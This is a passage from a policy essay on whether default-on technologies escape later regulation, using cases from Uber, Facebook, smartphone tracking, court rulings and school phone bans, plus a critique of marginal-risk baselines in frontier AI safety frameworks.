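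But popularity didn't protect Uber for long. In August 2018, when ride-hailing was much bigger in New York, the council stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars and prepared a minimum pay rate for drivers. By then the public had heard a lot about congestion and about taxi drivers ruined by debt. The limit on licences still took the existing fleet as its starting point, since cars that already had a licence could stay on the road.

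Companies sometimes win regulatory fights without customer support deciding the outcome. In 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a measure backed by Uber and its rival Lyft that would have spared their drivers fingerprint checks. Both companies stopped operating in the city. They returned a year later because the state legislature had overridden Austin's rules. That victory looks more like the result of ordinary lobbying than of pressure from customers.

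An appeal to users can also backfire. In March 2024 the video app TikTok urged its American users to call Congress and oppose a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Many did, and some legislators took the calls as proof of the influence they feared. A House committee approved the bill unanimously the same day, and it became law in April. Yet TikTok's popularity probably helped it later, when President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while arranging a sale.

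Default-on AI features are less suited to lobbying by users than Uber was. Uber's passengers had chosen the app and opened it whenever they needed a ride, so they would have noticed immediately if it disappeared. Many people have an AI assistant in their search bar only because a company put it there. They may not notice if it disappears, and asking them to defend it might remind them that they never wanted it. People who seek out a chatbot are much more likely to write to a politician about it. If lobbying by users is an important cause of lax rules, products that people chose should be harder to regulate than ones that companies switched on for them.

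Businesses that build on a feature are more likely to lobby for it. A software firm whose product depends on another company's AI model has money at stake and staff who follow legislation. Such a firm doesn't care whether consumers approve of the default, as long as the model stays available on the same terms.

### Compared with what?

Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, often take existing products as their starting point through marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen reference point. If anyone can find instructions for making a poison with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats them adds little danger. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging models with freely downloadable weights by how much they add to the risk from existing technology.

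The reference point can also be another AI model, in which case it changes whenever a competitor releases a new one. Several companies have written this kind of comparison into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

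The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework defines the most serious risk as a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which excludes a model that only does what others already can.

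The EU has a narrower version in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, its developer has lighter duties for that risk and, for example, does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators.

The code sets conditions for both models. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out, or have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, which in practice rules out most rivals' closed models. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

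The new model must then satisfy three tests:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, use or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

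These conditions make it difficult to weaken safety step by step. A developer can't cite a careless rival's model that it knows little about, and any reference model released after the code must have passed the full assessment. The conditions are weaker for older models. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed that assessment, provided nobody has good reason to think it unacceptable. Models that companies had already released can therefore become a standard for later ones.

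### Ten small steps

Suppose a rule allows each new model to carry up to 5% more risk than the last. If the first model has a risk of 100, the next may have 105 and the one after that 110.25. After ten more releases, the risk could reach 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, which is 63% higher than the first model's even though no single release added more than 5%.

The drift is faster when developers compare their models with each other's. If five companies each released two models a year and measured each one against the latest from any company, there could be ten successive increases in risk a year. If every release used the full 5% allowance, the risk after two years would be 165% above the start. Developers won't always use the full allowance, and nobody can measure these risks to within 5%. But imprecise measurement makes the problem worse if developers treat every increase too small to detect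 as no increase.

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen criticise this use of marginal risk in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025). They argue that the marginal risk found depends on the baseline, and that comparing a model with other recent models can hide growth in total risk. This is the same problem as Pauly's shifting baseline for fish stocks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a related criticism.

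Defenders of marginal risk reply that it is the right measure for a single release. Withholding a model can prevent only the harm it would have added. If a rival's equally capable model is already available, withholding a new one deprives people of its benefits and protects hardly anyone. Releasing it may reduce the danger if it has better safeguards and draws users away from the rival.

This is correct if the rival's model stays as available and as dangerous as it is now. But the rival might add safeguards or withdraw the model, and a second source makes either step less effective. The release may also give a third company an excuse to do the same. Each developer can then truthfully report that it added very little, which leaves nobody responsible for the 63%.

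A company can't control what its competitors do, so it has reason to take their models as given. A regulator can set a standard for all companies at once, but it gives up this main advantage over them if it takes each existing model as given when judging the next. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk has a similar limitation, because it can permit a series of small increases that add up to one it would rule out.

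### Fixing the baseline

One remedy is to keep the reference point fixed. In the example, a rule that no model may exceed the original risk by more than 5% would keep the limit at 105, however many releases followed. A regulator could also let developers compare each model with the previous one but cap the total increase. A 20% cap would allow three increases of 5%, which would bring the risk to about 116, but a fourth would exceed the cap.

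OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline for part of its framework. To decide whether a model has reached the "High" level of biological and chemical capability, it asks how much the model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Later chatbots don't count towards that baseline, so OpenAI can't call a model harmless merely because other chatbots would help a novice just as much. The framework still allows OpenAI's safeguards to vary with what rivals do.

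Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. Testing people with only the tools of 2021 becomes harder over time, and a strict limit could stop a careful company from releasing a model that adds no risk beyond that of models already available, leaving users with its less careful competitors. One way to address this is for developers to consider marginal risk when deciding on a release, while a regulator tracks total risk from a fixed date. If the total passes a set level, the regulator would tighten the rules for everybody, including for models already on the market.

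The choice of baseline date would be contentious. A 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, while under a July 2025 baseline, nearly three years of rapid releases would count as normal. Companies with models already on the market would have reason to argue for the later date.

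## What happened with social media defaults?

Facebook has been switching on new features for all its users since 2006, long enough to see how regulators eventually responded. Four defaults drew serious objections: the News Feed, the Beacon advertising programme, a change to privacy settings in December 2009, and face recognition for photographs.

### News Feed

On 5 September 2006, Facebook put a News Feed on every user's home page. Until then, people had to visit a friend's profile to see a new relationship status or new photographs. The feed collected these updates and showed them to all of that person's friends. It showed them only what they could already see on the profile, but users could not turn it off.

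Users objected at once. A student at Northwestern University started a protest group on Facebook that passed 745,000 members in 72 hours, according to Time. One of the feed's creators later told Fortune (2016) that about 10% of users had threatened to quit or boycott the site. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised within days and gave people control over which of their actions appeared. But users still could not turn the feeds off entirely, according to Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed*.

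*Privacy as information access and illusory control* (Hoadley, Xu and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 172 Facebook users at Pennsylvania State University a month after the launch. When they first found out about the feed, 68% had reacted negatively, and 29% very negatively. A month later, 49% were uncomfortable with what it showed, but only 6% were very uncomfortable. The two questions differed and the first relied on memory, so this is at most a hint that people were getting used to the feed.

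About half of these users had changed their privacy settings, and 56% were less willing to reveal things about themselves, yet none reported closing an account. The other 118 respondents were not on Facebook, but they had never joined, so the sample included no one who had left. Facebook's membership grew every day during the protest, and ten years later the feed was the main way people used the site. The company had given up some control over the feed's contents but kept it on by default, and no regulator intervened.

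### Beacon

In November 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which told members' friends what the members had done on other companies' websites. If a member rented a film from Blockbuster, all her friends would learn the title unless she clicked an icon in a pop-up window that appeared for about ten seconds. Chief Justice John Roberts (2013) recounted in *Marek v. Lane* that the websites also sent Facebook information about people who had no Facebook account.

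This time the outcry changed the default. After about a month, Facebook made Beacon opt-in and let members turn it off altogether. Nineteen people sued in August 2008, and in the 2009 settlement Facebook agreed to end the programme and pay $9.5 million. About $3 million went to lawyers, costs and the named plaintiffs, while the other 3.66 million people in the case received nothing. The remaining money went to a new privacy foundation, whose three-person board included Facebook's director of public policy.

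In *Lane v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court upheld the settlement in an opinion by Judge Procter Hug (2012). The trial judge had cited the fact that only 108 people opted out and four objected as one reason for approving it. But everyone was included unless they opted out, so these low numbers were weak evidence of support.

Roberts pointed out that nothing in the settlement stopped Facebook from relaunching the same programme under a new name. In 2011 the company introduced a similar feature, "frictionless sharing", which let apps such as Spotify post people's activity automatically once they had authorised the app. Facebook also kept the less visible part of Beacon. It continued to collect data on what people did on other websites, through "Like" buttons and tracking code, without announcing it to their friends. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $90 million over its tracking of logged-out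 users in 2010 and 2011, but it still collects data from other sites.

### The settings change of December 2009

Facebook's next big change overrode choices that people had already made. In December 2009 it began treating everyone's name, profile picture, gender, friend list, networks and followed pages as public. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information, and about 2.5 million had hidden their picture from people who found them by searching. Facebook cancelled both kinds of choice, according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012). (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency.)

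Facebook made every user click through a "Privacy Wizard", where it promised more control and offered new "recommended" settings alongside the old ones. The FTC alleged that Facebook did not adequately explain that some of the old choices would stop working. Facebook soon brought back the setting for friend lists, but put it where few people would find it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the FTC within days. Facebook replied that it had discussed the changes with regulators, including the FTC, before making them, according to the Associated Press' *Privacy watchdog files complaint against Facebook* (2009). The FTC announced a settlement almost two years later, in November 2011, and made it final in August 2012. The settlement required Facebook to get people's express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo independent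 audits for 20 years. Facebook paid no fine, and the FTC stressed that the company had admitted nothing.

The FTC judged the change against what Facebook had promised and what users had already chosen. Because the case concerned broken promises, the fact that everyone was used to public profiles by 2011 was no defence. This baseline protects only choices people have already had a chance to make, which is a weakness when a wholly new feature, such as the News Feed in 2006, overrides no earlier setting. The order also did not reverse the whole change, since names and profile pictures stayed public.

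### Had the norm changed?

In January 2010, Zuckerberg defended Facebook's approach by saying that people had become comfortable sharing "more openly and with more people", as Dark Reading reported. He presented the company as keeping up with a social norm. But the ACLU of Northern California's *Is Privacy on Facebook So Last Decade?* also quotes him as saying "we decided these would be the new social norms", which sounds more as if the company was setting the norm.

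Data from *Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) can test the first claim. The study followed 5,076 Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly undergraduates when it began. Once a year from November 2005 to May 2011, the researchers viewed the profiles from an account that belonged to the university's network but had no friends, and recorded which of 12 kinds of information were visible. The table shows six of them.

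| Visible to a stranger | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Home town | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Birth date | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political views | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Phone number | 34% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The 2009 figures are from October, two months before the settings change and three months before Zuckerberg's remark. Over the previous four years, these users had become much more private towards strangers. Some of the figures then jumped, and most of those had not fallen back by May 2011.

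The jump was limited to some kinds of profile information. In April 2010, Facebook had converted parts of the profile, including home towns, schools and favourite music, into links to public pages. The screen introducing this change offered "Link All" and "Ask Me Later", with a smaller option to choose pages individually and no button to refuse. Birth dates and political views, which Facebook did not convert, became even less visible. If the students had become more open in general, this information should have become more visible too. Stutzman and colleagues therefore attribute the reversal to Facebook's changes of December 2009 and April 2010.

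This is persuasive, but the study covers early users at one university, who were also growing older and looking for jobs. More than a year passed between the 2009 and 2010 snapshots, so the researchers could not fully separate the effects of the two changes. Home addresses also became more visible for a time, from 8% to 10%, which the conversion to pages explains less well.

Zuckerberg was right that people were sharing more. Facebook reported in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year, and Stutzman and colleagues infer that most of the increase was meant for friends. People were sharing less with strangers, but Facebook, outside apps and, indirectly, advertisers gained from everything they posted. A regulator who looked only at public profiles in late 2010 would have seen growing openness and might have mistaken the effect of a default for a new norm. Any posts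 that the 2009 defaults made public and people never hid were still available when Meta began training AI on European users' public posts in 2025.

### Face recognition

Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions in December 2010 and extended it to most countries by June 2011. The software computed a numerical template of a person's face from photographs in which friends had tagged her. It then compared new photographs with the template and suggested her name to whoever was uploading them. People could turn the feature off, but many did not know that Facebook held a template of their face.

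The public reaction was mild compared with the revolt over the News Feed, and most of the pressure came from privacy groups and regulators. EPIC asked the FTC to make Facebook get consent before creating face recognition profiles (EPIC, *FTC Facebook Settlement*), but the 2012 order didn't require this. Facebook turned off face recognition in Europe that year after an audit by the Irish data protection authority. When it offered the feature there again in 2018, it asked users to opt in.

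Illinois had already passed a law in 2008, before Facebook acted, that requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face and lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 for a violation. Legislators passed it after a company that handled payments by fingerprint went bankrupt, leaving customers unsure who would get their data. Facebook users sued under this law in 2015. In February 2021 a judge approved a settlement of $650 million, which gave about 1.6 million people at least $345 each. The Beacon settlement had been worth about $2.60 for each person affected, but those people received none of the money.

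Mass deployment increased what Facebook might owe, because Illinois law set damages per person. The state did not abandon its rule even though photo tagging was popular. In 2016 a state senator proposed an exemption for digital photographs that would have undercut the lawsuit, but shelved it after protests. In 2024 the state limited damages to one award per person but kept the consent requirement.

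Federal regulators moved more slowly. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the FTC's 2012 order. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Facebook had told tens of millions of people that face recognition would be off unless they turned it on, when theirs was already on. The new order required express consent for new uses of face recognition, and that September Facebook began making the feature opt-in for everyone.

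In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, but most had not chosen a feature that the company had once switched on for nearly everyone. Meta said it still saw a future for the technology in some products. In 2024 it paid Texas $1.4 billion over Tag Suggestions, under another state law that predated the feature.

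Meta brought back face recognition in October 2024, when it began testing the technology to detect fraudulent ads that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. It planned to enrol public figures automatically and let them opt out, while account holders could choose whether to submit a video of their face. Meta initially excluded the European Union, Britain, South Korea, Texas and Illinois. When it extended the celebrity protection to the EU and Britain in March 2025, it asked public figures to opt in. Strict rules had evidently changed the default there, but Meta was still interested in the technology. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that the company planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses.

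### How long the permission lasted

Users ended Beacon's default in a month. The FTC announced a settlement over the 2009 settings change almost two years later. Face tagging lasted more than eight years in the United States before the agency demanded consent, compared with less than two in Europe. The longest gap was for the News Feed, which Facebook introduced 17 years before the EU's Digital Services Act began requiring the largest platforms, in August 2023, to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

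Even when platforms offered an alternative, the personalised feed could remain the default. Facebook and Instagram also kept switching people back to it after they had chosen the alternative. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make users' choices last, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. California and New York have gone further for children, with 2024 laws that bar companies from giving minors addictive personalised feeds without a parent's consent, which turns an opt-out default into an opt-in one.

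In February 2026 the European Commission challenged the design of such feeds more directly. Its preliminary view was that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok already offered tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission thought they were too easy to dismiss and that parental controls took too much time and skill to set up. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scrolling and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not a ruling. Even so, the Commission was willing to question features that had been standard across the industry for years, and it did not consider an off switch sufficient.

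These features may have escaped regulation for so long partly because their harms are hard to see in any single post. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that checking individual pieces of content misses harms that build up through repeated exposure. They caution that repetition alone doesn't prove harm, and that social media can guide what researchers measure in AI but doesn't prove that AI will have the same effects. If this explanation is right, regulators were slow because the evidence took years to collect, and they would have been slow even if nobody had grown used to the feeds.

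Regulators responded much faster to a newer TikTok feature. TikTok Lite launched in France and Spain in April 2024 with a programme that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, TikTok suspended the programme two days later, and by August the company had made a binding promise to withdraw it from the EU. The contrast with infinite scrolling fits the lock-in hypothesis, since few people or businesses yet depended on the rewards. But rewarding people for watching is also a more blatant inducement than an endless feed, so the response may have been faster partly because the feature looked worse.

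### Australia's minimum age

Australia has moved furthest from the earlier permissive treatment of social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The law does not exempt existing users, so companies had to remove accounts that children already had. In a YouGov poll taken before Parliament passed the law in November 2024, 77% of Australians supported the ban. Most Australians did not regard children's access as an entitlement, even after almost two decades of mass use.

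The law has changed children's behaviour much less. Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But the online safety regulator, eSafety, found that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the ban began. The share of children with accounts had fallen only from 52% to 42%, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Children can still view social media without an account because the law restricts only accounts. Most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, and their parents knew less about it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026).

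A smaller study later in the year had similar results. Researchers surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Although 57 had lost an account since the ban, 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). The researchers suggest that limited enforcement and easy workarounds may explain the result. Only 60 of the teenagers had been asked to verify their age.

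The Australian government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in that a rule can express a standard even when many teenagers break it. But a shop has to check each customer who wants a drink, whereas the platforms already had children with accounts, friends on the service and several years' experience using it. The law removed the platforms' permission to serve those children in a single day, and most of them were still on the platforms the following July.

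## What happened with smartphone tracking?

Apple controls the iPhone's operating system, iOS, and Google controls Android, so together they decide what data nearly every phone app may collect. Either company can change a default for hundreds of millions of people with one update. For years, both let apps collect a great deal of data without asking users.

### What apps could take

In December 2010 the Wall Street Journal tested 101 popular apps. It found that 56 sent the phone's unique identification number to other companies without the user's knowledge or consent, and 47 sent its location. The number let advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps, and its owner could not change it. iPhone apps already needed people's permission to use their location, but not to read their address book. King (2012) described how developers of iPhone and Android apps could copy people's contacts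 and photos, with little to restrain them except their contracts with Apple or Google.

In February 2012 a developer noticed that Path, a small social network, was uploading its users' entire address books. In the scandal that followed, members of Congress wrote to Apple, which promised to require permission. From that September, iPhone apps could read contacts, calendars or photos only if the user agreed.

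The same update gave each iPhone a resettable advertising identifier to replace the permanent number. Apps still received it automatically. Apple put a setting called "Limit Ad Tracking" in an obscure menu, but until 2016 turning it on did not stop apps from receiving the identifier. Access to contacts became opt-in after a public row, but the identifier, which few people had heard of, stayed on by default for almost nine more years.

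### Asking at the wrong time

Android showed people what an app could access only when they installed it. They could either accept the whole list of permissions or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read these lists, using an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 more in the autumn of 2011. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that permissions existed.

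The survey also asked people what three of the permissions allowed, and only 3% answered all three questions correctly. The researchers also made a mistake when they wrote a question about the camera permission. They assumed it did not cover stored photos, then discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without any permission.

Most survey respondents said they had rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could give details of a time they had done so. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority might warn other users through reviews. Tapping "accept" was little evidence that those other users approved of the permissions.

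For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged 27 million requests from installed apps for protected data or functions, more than 100,000 per person per day. Three-quarters of the requests came when the person had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came when the screen was off. Many were harmless checks for an internet connection, but apps also requested people's locations thousands of times a day. Android's GPS icon, which was supposed to alert people, appeared for 0.04% of location requests.

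At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and the group would have blocked 35% of requests overall. Participants objected more often when the app was in the background (43%) than when it was visible (29%), and the less they expected a request, the more likely they were to want it blocked. The sample was small, and Wijesekera and colleagues acknowledge that people might have allowed more requests if they had understood why an app needed the data.

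Android phones had been on sale for six years by then, and apps had been collecting data in the background throughout. Yet people had not come to expect this default-on collection, let alone approve of it, because they had no way to see it happening.

In October 2015 Android began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, as iPhones already did. People seem to answer these prompts with some care. Cao (2020) followed 1,780 Android users in ten countries for 30 days. A version of the research published in 2021 reported that people were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected. They refused about half as often when the app gave a reason.

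Asking only once can still give an app more access than the user wants. Someone who lets an app use her location while she is looking at a map may not want it to check again overnight. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed software that would learn each person's preferences and ask again when the circumstances changed. In a field study of 131 people, the software made about a quarter as many mistakes as asking once. Apple had introduced a simpler remedy in 2014 by letting people allow location access only while using an app, and Google did the same in 2019.

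### Apple reverses a default

Apple announced App Tracking Transparency (ATT) in June 2020 and introduced it in April 2021 with iOS 14.5. An app must now get a user's permission before combining their data with data from other companies' apps and websites for advertising. The prompt offers "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Until the user chooses "Allow", the app receives a row of zeros instead of the advertising identifier.

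The share of people who refuse tracking depends on which users are counted. Flurry, an analytics company, reported in May 2021 that only 4% of American users of the new iOS, and 12% worldwide, were allowing tracking. Newspapers concluded that 96% of Americans had refused. But Flurry's early figures appear to have included people using apps that had not yet shown them the prompt. When it later counted only apps that had shown the prompt, about a quarter of users worldwide were allowing tracking. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app makers, put the figure at 46% of people who had seen the prompt in the apps it covered. By the last two figures, roughly half to three-quarters of those asked refused.

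Because people have to choose, their answers are better evidence of what they want than the number who left the old setting alone. The evidence isn't neutral, since "track" is an unflattering word for what advertisers do. But even by the lowest estimate, about half of the people asked objected to a practice that had been standard for more than a decade.

The change was expensive for companies that depended on the old default. In February 2022 Meta estimated that it would reduce the company's revenue that year by about $10 billion, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Users may also have benefited. The economist Bo Bian and colleagues compared US zip codes with different shares of iPhone owners, and estimated that where the share was 10% higher, ATT cut complaints about financial fraud by about 3%.

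ATT did not end tracking. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change and found about the same number of tracking tools in both. Some apps identified phones by combining their technical details, which Apple's rules forbid.

No legislature made Apple do this. The United States had no general privacy law. An EU directive amended in 2009 requires companies to get consent before reading information from someone's device, unless the service needs it, but regulators rarely enforced this rule on phones. In January 2023, France's data protection authority fined Apple €8 million for breaking the French version of the rule, because iPhones had allowed targeted advertising in Apple's own App Store by default.

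Apple makes most of its money from devices and services, so it could afford to restrict other companies' advertising. Google, which depends on advertising, has been more cautious. Since late 2021 Android users have been able to delete their advertising identifier, but it stays active unless they do. In October 2025 Google abandoned its plan to replace the identifier with something more private. The companies' business models can explain why the defaults diverged, but users' expectations can't, because people in the same countries, under the same laws, had lived with tracking for about equally long on both kinds of phone.

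### Fines for changing the rule

French advertising groups complained to their country's competition authority in October 2020, before ATT started. The authority refused to suspend it, but fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It accepted Apple's aim of protecting privacy but objected to the method. Many publishers already had to ask for consent under European law, so their users saw two requests. Users could block tracking by refusing once, but had to agree twice to allow it. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million on similar grounds in December 2025.

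Apple also seemed to treat itself more leniently than other companies. It defines tracking as combining data from different companies, so it can use data from across its own services without showing the ATT prompt. In February 2025, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that this might be unlawful self-preferencing. Later that year, Apple warned that it might have to withdraw ATT in Europe.

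The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that Apple must change its prompts within four months of receiving the decision and that its commitments last seven years. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), the new prompt will no longer show a warning hand or use the word "tracking", and publishers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why advertising pays for their apps. The authority's president said Apple may still protect users beyond the legal minimum, according to iClarified's *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (2026).

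More challenges followed. Holt (2026), in *Apple has been sued for $2.7 billion over App Tracking Transparency rules*, reported a claim that the policy was stricter on other developers than on Apple. *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026) reported that Poland's competition authority ordered Apple in October to change ATT for much the same reason. ZAW (2026) argued that the German decision gives companies a substantial basis for claiming damages, though as the German advertising association that had complained about ATT, it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

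None of the authorities restored the old default, and apps must still ask permission to track users. The authorities compared Apple's treatment of other companies with its treatment of itself, not with what advertisers could do before 2021. But businesses built around the old default had the money and motive to fight the new one for six years. Users who preferred to be asked had no comparable organisation and relied mostly on Apple, whose own advertising business stood to gain from the change.

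The German redesign may also show how much the wording mattered. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse found in experiments that changing the wording of a request changed how many people agreed to it. If many more Germans allow tracking after the redesign, some of the earlier refusals were reactions to Apple's phrasing.

### Phones and the Supreme Court

American courts have treated the spread of smartphones as a reason to protect privacy more, although the "general public use" condition in Kyllo, the thermal imaging case, would suggest the opposite.

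Police had long been free to search whatever an arrested person was carrying, such as a wallet or a cigarette packet. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riley v. California* (2014) generally required a warrant to search phones because they differed from such items in both the amount and the kind of information they held. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as saying that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". Public opinion had little influence on the ruling, since people in the survey taken two weeks earlier had not expected much privacy for an arrested person's phone.

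In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court considered records of which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. Under Smith v. Maryland, a 1979 case about dialled numbers, people generally lost their privacy in information they gave to a company. The Court voted five to four not to apply that rule to the location records. It reasoned that people had not really chosen to share their movements, because carrying a phone was "indispensable to participation in modern society" (opinion text, FindLaw).

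The U.S. government tried to limit this reasoning before the Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, police obtained a warrant for data on every phone Google had located within 150 metres of the credit union around that time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users and eventually named three, including Okello Chatrie. The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes.

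Location History was opt-in, so the government argued that Chatrie had shared his movements voluntarily. Only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on, which showed that people could live without it. When the justices pressed the point, the government's lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80% had turned it on. Even the government, then, accepted that wider use would strengthen the case for protection.

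On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the idea of counting users. She asked what percentage would be enough, and whether people would lose their protection if a feature became less popular. She wrote that almost everything people do on a phone requires some kind of opt-in, and that they do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

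The majority also examined how Google had obtained consent. Google repeatedly asked people to turn on its location service, both when they created an account and when they set up its apps, and it warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not say how often Google would record their location or that the police might get the data. The service kept running even if people deleted the app they had used to turn it on. Over 500 million people had enabled it, but the Court did not treat that as evidence that they accepted the tracking or expected police to see the data.

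Justice Samuel Alito dissented. Most account holders did without Location History, which he considered strong evidence that it was optional. He complained that the new rule applied regardless of how widespread a technology was or how easily people could opt out. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He wrote that nobody knows whether the reasonable expectations test depends on what people do expect or what they should expect, and that judges are badly placed to determine either.

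These rulings can be reconciled with Kyllo because they concerned a different kind of device. The question in Kyllo was how many people owned the device police used to look into a home, while in the phone cases it was how many people carried a device that recorded their own lives. Police can argue that people should expect to be watched once a surveillance device is common. It is harder to argue that people agreed to be watched by carrying a phone, because everyone needs one. The Chatrie opinion quotes Kyllo on preserving the privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. By this logic, courts might also protect what people tell an AI assistant built into their phone, but so far the Court has applied it only to location data and the contents of phones.

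NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Chatrie extends Carpenter's protection from days or months of location records to a few hours. The protection is still limited. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so the defendant may still lose. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so apps can still collect and sell location data. As with ATT, a company changed the practice before the law did. In July 2025, Google moved Location History onto people's own phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

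### Phones in schools

School phone rules loosened as phones spread, then tightened. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, 91% of public schools prohibited non-academic phone use in the 2009–10 school year, but only 66% did in 2015–16. New York City lifted its ban in 2015, partly because parents wanted to be able to reach their children. The share of schools with a ban rose to 77% by 2019–20, and in September 2025 New York State began requiring its public schools to keep phones away from pupils for the whole school day.

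By August 2025, 35 American states had laws or rules restricting phones in schools, according to the Associated Press. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counted bans in 79 education systems at the end of 2024, about 40% of those it tracks. South Korea's ban on phones in class took effect in March 2026. As such rules have spread, support among American adults for banning phones during class has grown, from 68% in autumn 2024 to 74% the following summer in Pew Research Center surveys.

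The evidence on whether the bans work is mixed. David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large Florida school district that began enforcing a ban in 2023. Suspensions rose sharply in the first year, especially among Black pupils, and then began to fall. Test scores improved in the second year, perhaps partly because pupils had fewer unexcused absences. An English study of 1,227 pupils in 30 schools, published in 2025, found that mental wellbeing was no better in schools with strict rules. Pupils at those schools used their phones less during school, but not significantly less over the whole day. In the study with the strongest design, a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at ten Indian colleges, collecting phones before class raised grades by a small amount, 0.086 standard deviations. Those students were older than the pupils most bans cover.

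Schools relaxed their phone rules before 2016 as more pupils owned phones, which is what the lock-in hypothesis would predict. But the later bans came when nearly every teenager had a phone, so widespread ownership did not make the permission permanent. Schools were also unusually well placed to reverse it, because they didn't need Apple or Google to change anything and families could keep their phones. Teachers could enforce the rule in person every morning, which no regulator can do for an advertising identifier.

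## What happened with voice assistants?

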